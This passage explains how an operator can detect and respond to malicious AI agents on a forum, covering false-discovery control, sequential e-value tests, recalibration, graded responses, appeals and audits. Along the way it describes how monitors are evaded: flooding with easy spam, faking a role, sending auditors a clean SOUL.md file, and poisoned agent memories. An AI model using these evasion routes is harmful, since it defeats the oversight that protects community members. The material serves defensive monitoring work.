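1. Calculate a p-value for each of the *m* agents and sort them from lowest to highest.
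2. Find the largest *k* for which the *k*-th lowest p-value is no more than *k* × *q* ÷ *m*, where *q* is the chosen false discovery rate.
3. Flag the *k* agents with the lowest p-values.

Suppose four of ten agents have p-values of 0.004, 0.012, 0.031 and 0.038, and the other six have p-values of 0.09 or more, all above their limits. With *q* at 10%, the first four limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04. The third p-value is above its limit, but the procedure still flags all four agents because the fourth is below its limit.

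For 67 flags among 10,000 agents at a false discovery rate of 10%, the 67th p-value must be no higher than

67 × 0.10 ÷ 10,000 = 0.00067

With *n* benign calibration cases, the smallest possible conformal p-value is 1 ÷ (*n* + 1), so the operator needs about 1,500 cases to reach this level. With 500, the smallest p-value would be about 0.002, and the procedure could not flag 67 agents however suspicious they were. Even with 1,500, all 67 would have to score above every calibration case to be flagged.

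The required p-value is close to 0.075%, the false positive rate calculated earlier for nine in ten flags to be right. Unlike that calculation, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure does not require the operator to know the prevalence of malicious agents.

Conformal p-values from one calibration set are not independent, because unusually low calibration scores make every agent look more suspicious. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) treats this dependence as the main difficulty in using them for many tests. Bates and colleagues proved that the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure still limits the false discovery rate on average over calibration sets. Other procedures can fail, including Fisher's method, which combines all the p-values to test whether a community contains any outliers. With three agents to test for every calibration case, its nominal 5% error rate rises to about 20.5%.

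The proof also requires benign agents to be independent of one another. If a company updates 500 benign agents at once and they all start to look unusual, their low p-values raise *k*, which loosens the limit for all the other agents. Most of the flags could then be wrong.

Attackers that are easy to catch can also loosen the limit. In the community of 10,000, a procedure that catches 67 malicious agents would flag about 7 benign ones. If crude spam accounts that the detector catches easily replaced 500 of the benign agents, the procedure would flag about 59 benign agents. The false discovery rate would still be about 10%, but eight times as many innocent owners would be affected. An operator who has promised owners a low false positive rate therefore needs a fixed limit. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Benjamini Hochberg* argues that the procedure can be vulnerable to manipulation, even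 with conformal p-values.

### MADE and shared vehicle sensors

*MADE* (Zhao, Xiang and colleagues, 2023) applies these methods to vehicles that share sensor data to detect nearby objects. A malicious vehicle can send altered data that makes another vehicle miss or misplace an object. The receiving vehicle checks each partner with two tests. One measures how much the detected objects change when the vehicle adds the partner's data. The other uses a neural network trained on benign data to measure how unusual the partner's contribution is.

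Each test gives a conformal p-value. MADE uses the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to combine the two p-values for one partner, not to compare many partners. With a target of 5%, it flags the partner if either p-value is at most 0.025 or both are at most 0.05. The results on simulated traffic were:

| Attack strength | False positive rate, object test only | False positive rate, data test only | False positive rate, MADE | Detection rate, MADE |
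|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 15.0% | 2.5% | 7.6% | 59.3% |
| 0.10 | 13.8% | 1.8% | 6.9% | 95.8% |
| 0.20 | 12.4% | 1.5% | 5.5% | 94.7% |

MADE exceeded its 5% target in all three tests, probably because the calibration data came from eight scenes with two or three vehicles, while the test data came from three scenes with four. The calibration set for the object test contained 2,800 pairs of outputs, but outputs from so few scenes are far from independent. An agent community would have the same problem if the operator calibrated a detector in quiet threads and used it in crowded ones.

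MADE controls errors separately for each partner, so it would not limit the share of flags that are wrong across a community. Even if it met its target exactly, it could flag 495 of 9,900 benign agents (5%). Its scores are specific to vehicle sensors, so only its method of setting thresholds applies to language-model agents.

### Tests for continuous monitoring

The thresholds described so far apply to a single check, so false flags accumulate when the operator repeats it. A sequential test instead keeps a running total of the evidence and limits the chance that a benign agent is ever flagged.

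The statistician Abraham Wald developed the best-known version in the 1940s. It requires a model of benign behaviour and one of malicious behaviour. After each observation, the test multiplies a running ratio by

probability of the observation if malicious ÷ probability if benign

Suppose malicious agents name Larch in 35% of their answers and benign agents in 20%. Each answer that names Larch multiplies the likelihood ratio by 0.35 ÷ 0.20, or 1.75, and each answer that doesn't multiplies it by 0.65 ÷ 0.80, or about 0.81. For a false positive rate of 1% and a miss rate of 10%, Wald's approximate rule is to flag the agent when the ratio reaches 0.90 ÷ 0.01, or 90, and to clear it when the ratio falls to 0.10 ÷ 0.99, or about 0.10.

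Clearing an agent permanently is risky on a forum, since someone could hijack it later. The operator can instead drop the lower limit and flag an agent when its ratio reaches 100. A benign agent then has at most a 1% chance of being flagged, however long the operator watches. An agent that names Larch as often as Fenwick does would be flagged after about 80 answers on average.

This ratio is an e-value, a non-negative measure of evidence whose average is at most 1 if the agent is benign. It can be thought of as the money of a gambler who starts with 1 unit and bets against the agent being benign, at odds that give no expected profit if it is. If the agent is benign, the gambler has at most a 1% chance of turning 1 unit into 100. This limit holds at any stopping time, so the operator can check the evidence after every post and stop whenever it is strong enough.

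E-values from successive checks can be multiplied if each averages at most 1 for a benign agent, whatever happened before. An operator with only p-values can convert each one with

*e* = 1 ÷ (2 × √*p*)

A p-value of 0.005 gives an e-value of about 7.1. Three such results in a row multiply to about 354, which is above the limit of 100, so the agent is flagged. If the weekly p-values all use the same calibration set, an unrepresentative set can distort all of them. The operator therefore needs either new benign cases each week or the stricter p-values of Bates and colleagues, which have their own small risk of failure.

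A long harmless history can drive the ratio so low that a hijacked agent takes months to reach 100. To prevent this, the operator can split the ratio's starting value of 1 among several starting dates. If each month of a year gets one-twelfth and an agent turns malicious in June, the part that starts in June has to grow at most 1,200-fold for the total to reach 100. This takes about 120 answers at Fenwick's rate, but the earlier good behaviour no longer delays detection by lowering the ratio.

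E-values also work when the operator checks many agents at once. The e-BH procedure, a version of Benjamini-Hochberg for e-values, can flag 67 of 10,000 agents at a false discovery rate of 10% if each of the 67 has an e-value of at least about 1,493. Unlike the ordinary procedure, it allows any dependence between agents, provided the e-values are valid. *Boosting e-BH via conditional calibration* (2024) describes conformal e-values that lead to the same flags as the ordinary procedure with conformal p-values, so these e-values have no advantage in detection for a single check.

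Persistently unusual benign agents violate the assumption behind sequential tests. Odile names Larch in 37.5% of answers rather than 20%, so would reach 100 after about 60 answers, sooner than Fenwick. The test treats each new answer as further evidence of malice, although it only confirms the same harmless habit. A model of benign behaviour that allows for such habits would avoid this mistake but make Fenwick harder to catch.

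### Separate thresholds for roles and models

Benign agents in different roles may have different normal scores. An agent that reports prices every hour is more repetitive than one that debates philosophy, so a single threshold on repetition would flag many more price reporters than debaters. The operator can instead compare each agent with benign agents in the same role.

*When Agents Go Rogue* uses a separate benign average and threshold for each language model. Even for a single model, the best threshold ranged from 0.10 to 0.14 across the five attack tests.

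The main drawback of setting a separate threshold for each group is the amount of data required. A Neyman-Pearson threshold for a 1% limit needs 299 benign cases in each group, so 20 groups need 5,980. A group with fewer cases has to be given a higher limit or a lower confidence level, or be merged with a similar group. Separate thresholds can also reduce detection, because a malicious agent is harder to spot in a group where benign scores are high.

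Separate thresholds for different groups also give malicious owners a reason to lie. Suppose the threshold is 0.30 for price reporters and 0.12 for everyone else. A malicious agent with a score of 0.20 can avoid being flagged by claiming to be a price reporter. The operator should therefore define groups by facts it can verify, such as the age of an account or the communities where it posts. The operator usually can't verify which model an agent uses, and a role described in a profile proves little.

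If an agent's group is uncertain, the operator can calculate a p-value for each possible group and use the highest. This keeps the false positive rate within the limit for every group, but it also means judging malicious agents by the most lenient group. Using the lowest p-value would catch more malicious agents but also flag more benign ones. Even with groups, a benign agent that is unusual within its own group may still be flagged, and the operator may apply the wrong threshold to an agent that changes roles until they notice the change.

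### When benign behaviour changes

None of these guarantees holds after an arbitrary change in benign behaviour unless the operator collects new data. After a change of task like the one that made AcMAS flag every benign agent, 50 to 100 new records may be enough to recalculate the benign average. But to set a threshold with 95% confidence that the false positive rate is at most 1%, the operator needs at least 299 further benign cases.

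Old data may still be useful after both benign and malicious behaviour have changed. *Neyman-Pearson Classification under Both Null and Alternative Distributions Shift* (2025) presents a method that combines it with new data. The method first keeps the detection rules that satisfy limits on false positives in the old and new data, then looks among them for one that detects malicious cases nearly as well as possible in both datasets. The paper proves bounds on the resulting errors, but the method needs labelled examples of the new malicious behaviour, which a moderator may not have.

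Regularly recalibrating on agents that the detector has not flagged can lower the threshold each time, because the highest-scoring benign agents leave the calibration set. Suppose the operator sets a threshold that flags 1% of benign agents, removes those agents, and sets a new threshold that flags 1% of the rest. The new threshold flags about 2% of the original benign population. After ten such updates, the threshold flags about 10.5%.

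Malicious agents that went unflagged can end up in the calibration data and make the threshold too high. For example, if the target false positive rate is 1% and the ten highest-scoring of 1,000 calibration cases are malicious, those ten use up the whole allowance for false positives. The threshold then flags almost no benign agents, but it can miss malicious agents that score lower than those ten. Each recalibration therefore needs cases that someone has independently confirmed to be benign, including unusual ones that the detector flagged.

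An operator can detect some changes early by running its own benign agents. With 100 independent test agents and a 1% false positive rate, about one should be flagged in each check. If the rate is still 1%, five or more will be flagged in only about 0.3% of checks, so that result is a reason to recalibrate. The operator has to update the test agents as the community changes, for example by switching them to new models when other owners do. Otherwise, their scores may stay normal while the false positive rate for everyone else rises.

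## Acting on a flag and checking it afterwards

An operator can act on weak evidence as long as the response is mild, and save suspension for agents that further checks confirm.

### Matching the response to the evidence

The earlier cost rule compared one response with doing nothing. When several responses are available, each more severe one prevents more harm if the agent is malicious but costs more if it is benign. Moving up to the next response is worthwhile when

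*p* > extra cost if benign ÷ (extra cost if benign + extra harm prevented if malicious)

where *p* is again the probability that the agent is malicious. The table applies this to invented values, on a scale where a malicious agent that nobody stops does 100 units of harm.

| Response | Cost if the agent is benign | Harm prevented if it is malicious | Probability needed to go this far |
|---|---|---|---|
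| Watch more closely | 0.2 | 10 | 2% |
| Ask the owner | 1 | 20 | 7.4% |
| Limit the agent's reach | 10 | 60 | 18% |
| Suspend | 100 | 90 | 75% |
| Remove permanently | 400 | 100 | 97% |

Limiting an agent's reach could mean showing its posts to fewer members or blocking its links and private messages. If the only choices were suspension and doing nothing, a 53% probability that the agent is malicious would justify suspending it. Because limiting reach already prevents much of the harm, suspension requires a probability of 75%. In the community of 10,000 agents, an average flag had a 7% chance of being right. With these values, that is high enough to justify watching the agent more closely but slightly too low to justify asking its owner about it.

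The chat platform Discord uses a graded system like this for its human users. Discord (2026) reports that between March 2025 and March 2026 it took 6.3 million lesser actions, such as warnings and temporary restrictions, and permanently disabled 3.2 million accounts, not counting 47.8 million disabled for spam. The balance between lesser actions and disabled accounts depends on the offence. Discord took about 170 lesser actions for each account it disabled for hateful conduct, but disabled about 70 accounts for each lesser action it took for platform manipulation, such as running fake accounts.

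An operator can also restrict risky actions instead of whole agents. Pogorelec reports that 85% of 281,627 agent visits to commercial websites only read pages or compared products. The security company Cequence, which supplied the data, advises sites to apply extra identity checks and rate limits only to payments and changes to account control. The telecom carrier visited by a disguised but harmless agent let that traffic continue and monitored it. A forum could let a flagged agent keep posting but stop it from sending private messages until its owner replied.

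Restrictions are harder to correct when owners don't know about them. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to disclose when it rejects or downgrades a request over national security concerns. The operator can disclose the restriction and the rule behind it without revealing the score or the threshold, which could help an owner like Fenwick's.

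### Informing the owner

Canale and Soulis designed Agent Detector to inform people and never to block. When it finds an unapproved agent on a company computer, it shows the user a notice with the company's AI policy and a contact address, and records that the user accepted it. They give three reasons:

- Blocking pushes people towards personal devices and websites that the company cannot see.
- Most employees who use unapproved agents mean no harm, so telling them about the policy and the approved alternatives is often the most effective control.
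- Companies already have other tools that can block a program or a web address.

Banning an owner from a forum can also drive them out of sight, since they can open a new account without the history that made the old one suspicious. The argument from good faith applies to Odile's owner but not to Fenwick's, who already knows about the hidden instruction.

Agent Detector repeats its notice at every scan while the agent remains, and Canale and Soulis warn that users may tire of it. An accepted notice also doesn't prove that anyone read it, because any program running under the user's account can create a record of acceptance. This would be a bigger problem in an agent community, where an agent could answer a notice meant for its owner. The operator should therefore contact owners through a separate channel, such as a verified email address.

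### Removing an agent or correcting it

Removing an agent can disrupt the work of others that depend on it. *When Agents Go Rogue* measured this on HotPotQA, a set of questions that require several linked facts. Five agents with different roles worked on each question, and attackers had planted false information in some agents' memories. G-Safeguard and BlindGuard, which cut off the agents they flag, completed 68% and 66% of the tasks. AcMAS, which detects unusual activations and corrects them, completed 96%.

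To correct an agent, AcMAS moves its activation towards the benign average and has the model write its reply again. The size of the move depends on how far the activation is from that average:

share of the way moved = (distance − 0.12) ÷ (0.35 − 0.12)

The result stays between 0 and 1. An agent at a distance of 0.22 moves 43% of the way, while one just above the flagging threshold of 0.12 hardly moves. A false positive near the threshold therefore has little effect, apart from adding about 12% to the computing time for that reply.

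Because the three methods flag different agents, the comparison mixes the effect of the response with that of the detector. A further test kept AcMAS's detector and changed only the response. With correction, task completion was 0.98 and attacks succeeded in 5% of cases. With removal, task completion was 0.68 and attacks succeeded in 15%. These are the same two scores G-Safeguard had, although AcMAS detects malicious agents much more accurately. If the match is not a mistake, most of the lost work came from removing agents that other agents needed, and a more accurate detector would not have prevented that loss.

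Task completion counts any final answer, right or wrong. The share of correct answers shows more clearly what each response achieved:

| Condition | Common-sense questions | School mathematics | HotPotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 98.9% | 82.8% | 62.1% |
| Attack, no defence | 16.1% | 9.0% | 4.4% |
| G-Safeguard (removal) | 78.9% | 63.9% | 35.5% |
| BlindGuard (removal) | 73.5% | 58.1% | 33.2% |
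| AcMAS (correction) | 98.6% | 81.3% | 61.9% |

Removal was much better than no defence, but correction restored almost all the lost accuracy. In one example, a team has to name the country where the author of *The Lord of the Rings* was born. One agent has a false memory that J. R. R. Tolkien was born in England. If the defence removes that agent, the team has no birthplace to work with. Once corrected, the agent gives the right birthplace, Bloemfontein, and the team answers South Africa. The benign average contains nothing about Tolkien, so the model presumably knew the fact from training. Correction might not work so well for a fact that exists only in the altered memory.

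Few forum operators can use this method, since it needs access to activations. They also need it less, because removing an agent is less disruptive on a forum, where most agents don't share a task. The nearest equivalent is to repair what went wrong, such as by deleting one post or asking an owner to restore a tampered SOUL.md file from a backup. That suits a hijacked agent, but it would not change Fenwick, whose owner wrote the malicious instruction.

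### A second check

Before a severe response, the operator can send flagged agents to a second check. In the community of 10,000, the detector made 67 correct flags and 901 false ones. Suppose the second check confirms 90% of malicious agents and wrongly confirms 5% of benign ones. If its errors are independent of the detector's, the result is

67 × 0.90 = 60 correct flags, and 901 × 0.05 = 45 false ones

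Precision rises from 7% to 57%, but seven more malicious agents go undetected. Only 0.45% of the 9,900 benign agents receive a confirmed flag, down from 9.1%.

Whether the checks make independent errors matters more here than how accurate the second check is. Suppose half of the 901 benign agents are behavioural twins and fail every check. About 450 of them stay flagged, along with 5% of the other half, or 23. Precision is then 60 ÷ (60 + 473), or about 11%. A third check of the same kind would raise precision to 96% if all errors were independent. With the twins, it would lower precision slightly, because it would wrongly clear another six malicious agents while the twins stayed flagged. Even 16 twins among the 901 would bring precision after the second check down to 50%.

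A second language model that reads the same posts may repeat the mistakes of the first, so the second check should use different evidence, such as the owner's financial ties or the agent's answers to questions. *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Facebook and Instagram users who lost their accounts by mistake could often appeal only to more AI. The first verdict can also sway human reviewers, so the operator should hide the score from them and include some agents already known to be benign among the cases they review.

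An operator can test whether the two checks are independent by running both on agents known to be benign. Of 1,000 such agents, the detector would wrongly flag about 91. If the second check is independent, it would also flag four or five of those. If it flags around 48, the two checks share a weakness and the 57% precision figure is too high.

### Waiting for a pattern

Another way to avoid acting on a single flag is to wait for more. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* analyses waiting-time policies, which set how long a security team should wait before acting on a signal. The best policy is hard to apply in many situations, so the paper also derives a simpler "myopic" one. In simulations, the myopic policy outperformed two common alternatives, the Bayes policy and *m*-strike policies, where the team acts after a fixed number of signals.

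In the community of 10,000, suppose the operator acts only on agents that fail at least three of four weekly checks. If the checks are independent, it acts on 60 malicious agents and 28 benign ones. Precision is 68%, but most of the malicious agents have four weeks in which to do harm. In that time, an agent like Fenwick would recommend Larch about 43 more times. An agent that steals passwords could do most of its damage on the first day.

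A simple calculation that looks one week ahead shows how long to wait. Waiting exposes the community to another week's harm if the agent is malicious. If the agent is benign, there is a 90.9% chance that it will pass the next check and avoid a wrongful suspension. The operator should act now if

*p* × harm per week > (1 − *p*) × 0.909 × cost of a wrongful suspension

| Consecutive weekly flags | Probability that the agent is malicious | Weekly harm that justifies acting now, as a multiple of the cost of a wrongful suspension |
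|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 12 |
| 2 | 36% | 1.7 |
| 3 | 80% | 0.2 |

The right number of flags therefore depends on the suspected harm, but a fixed three-strike rule uses the same number for every harm. This calculation slightly favours waiting, because it leaves out malicious agents that pass the next check and escape. It also assumes that checks are independent, so it would be wrong for an agent with a persistent harmless habit like Odile's.

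The operator can reduce the harm from delay by limiting what an agent can do in the meantime. Without enough reviewers, though, the delay will be longer than planned. If 968 flags arrive each week and reviewers can handle 100, the queue grows by 868 a week, and agents suspended while they wait stay suspended for longer.

Some precautions don't require a flag. *A Markov Decision Process Model for Intrusion Tolerance Problems* (2025) uses a deliberately simple model with three system states and three actions. In that model, even with perfect detectors, responding in the middle of an intrusion was sometimes worse in the long run than occasionally resetting the system. A forum could similarly make every agent's access key expire each month, which would lock out some hijackers without accusing anyone. This would slightly inconvenience everyone, and it wouldn't stop a malicious owner, who would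 renew the key.

### Verified identity

Knowing who operates an agent can settle some cases where malicious and harmless agents behave the same way. If a known company runs a fleet of agents, that explains why they all change browser on the same day. A verified owner can also answer questions, link several accounts to one person and be held responsible for false statements.

An agent cannot be identified by its name alone, because anyone can copy the name. The attackers who tried stolen passwords under a popular agent's name made about one and a half times as many visits in a week as all the genuine agents that Cequence counted across five industries. Their behaviour revealed them, since every visit went to the sign-in page and returned errors.

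Digital signatures are harder to imitate. An agent's operator signs each request with a secret key, and the website checks the signature with a matching public key. This check is essential because anyone can make a certificate in a well-known company's name. An early version of Agent Detector read the company name in a program's signature without verifying the signature, so it could have identified a program with such a certificate as the company's with high confidence. Canale and Soulis corrected this in a later version.

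Even a genuine identity is weak evidence of intent. Fenwick's owner could pass an identity check, and a hijacked agent keeps its verified status. The operator could expose payments like the one from Larch by requiring owners to declare commercial ties and, if Larch cooperates, comparing the declarations with Larch's list of paid promoters. A false declaration would clearly break the rules, so the moderator would not have to infer a motive from the agent's posts.

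Failure to complete a check is weak evidence of malice, because many harmless users may also drop out. From July 2025 to March 2026, Discord users in Britain, Australia and Brazil completed only about 29% of nearly eight million age-check prompts. That total is a sum of monthly figures, so it may count some people more than once. These were age checks, not identity checks, but an operator who treated every unfinished check as suspicious could wrongly suspect a large majority of its members.

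### What appeals reveal

Appeals correct some mistakes and are one of the few public signs of how often moderators make them. Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) and *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) give figures for banned users of its AI models, and *Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs and billing separately* quotes the company's figures for the period between them.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded | Overturned as a share of bans |
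|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% | 0.37% |

The number of bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods, and the number overturned rose about 25-fold. The faster rise in overturned bans could be due to more mistakes, more generous reviewers or a different mix of bans. The bans also cover more than malicious use, since Anthropic may ban people for using its services from an unsupported region.

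Appeal success rates vary widely between platforms and offences. Discord removed penalties from 60,686 of the 585,307 accounts that appealed, or 10.4%. The rate was 21.5% for penalties related to self-harm, 3.0% for deceptive practices and 0.1% for violent extremism. These figures include appeals against warnings, and Discord says that a reversal does not necessarily mean the original decision was a failure. Automattic's *Appeals by Reporters* records that 42% of EU users' appeals on the blogging site Tumblr succeeded, 48% failed and the rest were duplicates.

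Outside reviewers may reach different conclusions. Appeals Centre Europe is an independent body that reviews disputes between people in the EU and social media platforms. It overturned 74% of platform decisions when it could examine the content, according to its *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026). This figure is not an error rate for bans, because it covers only disputed decisions and some of those concerned harmful posts that a platform had left up. It also excludes many suspended accounts, because platforms often fail to supply the content to review.

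The number of overturned bans usually understates the number of wrongful ones. Only about 3.5% of the accounts that Anthropic banned in early 2026 led to an appeal, and some owners with a good case may not have known how to appeal or thought it worth the trouble. Reviewers can also reject a valid appeal, especially if they rely on the same evidence that led the detector to flag the account. If 20% of wrongly banned users appealed and reviewers overturned 60% of those bans, only 12% of wrongful bans would be overturned. The 42,000 reversals would then imply 350,000 wrongful bans, or about 3% of all bans. The 20% and 60% are guesses, but they show that the error rate could be about eight times the reversal rate of 0.37%.

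Appeals can also err the other way, since a persuasive malicious owner may win one. Even with an exact count of wrongful bans, the operator could not calculate the false positive rate without knowing how many accounts were benign.

For an appeal to work, the operator has to keep the evidence, make suspensions reversible and tell the owner which rule it thinks the agent broke. MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process* (2026) reports that Meta's Oversight Board raised concerns about due process in how the company deactivates accounts.

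### Auditing a random sample

Appeals provide no information about malicious agents that the detector missed. Members' reports are also unreliable evidence because, as Discord points out, one incident can produce many reports while other harmful activity produces none. To estimate how many malicious agents there are and how many the detector misses, the operator needs to investigate a random sample that includes unflagged agents.

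A simple random sample would contain few malicious agents, so it is better to sample flagged and unflagged agents separately. In the community of 10,000, the detector flags 968 agents and leaves 9,032 unflagged. Suppose investigators examine 200 of the flagged agents and find 14 malicious, then examine 1,000 of the unflagged ones and find 4. The estimates are:

- malicious agents among the flagged: 14 ÷ 200 × 968 = 68
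- malicious agents among the unflagged: 4 ÷ 1,000 × 9,032 = 36
- prevalence: (68 + 36) ÷ 10,000 = 1.0%
- detection rate: 68 ÷ (68 + 36) = 65%
- false positive rate: (968 − 68) ÷ (10,000 − 104) = 9.1%

The estimate of the false positive rate is fairly precise because sampling error among the flagged agents only puts it between about 8.7% and 9.4%. The detection rate is much less certain because it depends on only four malicious agents found in the unflagged group. The 95% interval for the share of malicious agents in that group implies a detection rate between 42% and 87%, before allowing for uncertainty among the flagged agents.

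Mistakes by the investigators can do even more damage. If they wrongly judged 1% of benign agents to be malicious, they would report about 14 malicious agents among the 1,000 unflagged ones instead of 4. The estimated detection rate would fall to about 38%, though the detector had not changed. Someone should therefore use other evidence to recheck every agent that the audit finds malicious.

The audit also misses malicious agents whose intent the investigators cannot establish. They may ask to see an agent's SOUL.md file, but Fenwick's owner could send a clean copy. If they believed it, they would count Fenwick as benign, which would lower the estimate of prevalence and make a correct flag look like a false positive. The operator can partly compensate by planting its own malicious agents, whose intent is certain, and counting how many the detector catches, but this measures detection only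 for tactics the operator has thought of.

Operators can begin audits before the detector affects anyone. Canale and Soulis recommend a silent first phase in which a detector records its findings but shows no notices, so the organisation can measure false positives in its own population. Operators can also use the benign agents they identify in an audit, including unusual ones, for later calibration.

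### When to recalibrate

The operator should measure the false positive rate again after any change that could alter the scores of benign agents, for example when a popular framework changes its default files, many owners switch models, a new topic community opens or the moderator model changes. Lists of known agents also need regular updates. Canale and Soulis note that companies rename products and add network addresses, and that OpenClaw appeared after they had designed their catalogue.

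Some changes show up only in the detector's results. In the example, about 968 flags a week would be normal, and chance alone would rarely move the number by more than 60. A rise to 1,100 would mean that either malicious agents had become more common or benign agents had started to look more suspicious. Auditing the newly flagged agents can show which. A sudden rise in successful appeals, or in flags on one group of agents, is also worth auditing.

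If the share of malicious agents fell from 1% to 0.5%, precision after the independent second check would fall from 57% to 40%. The operator could keep the same threshold but would need stronger evidence before suspending an agent.
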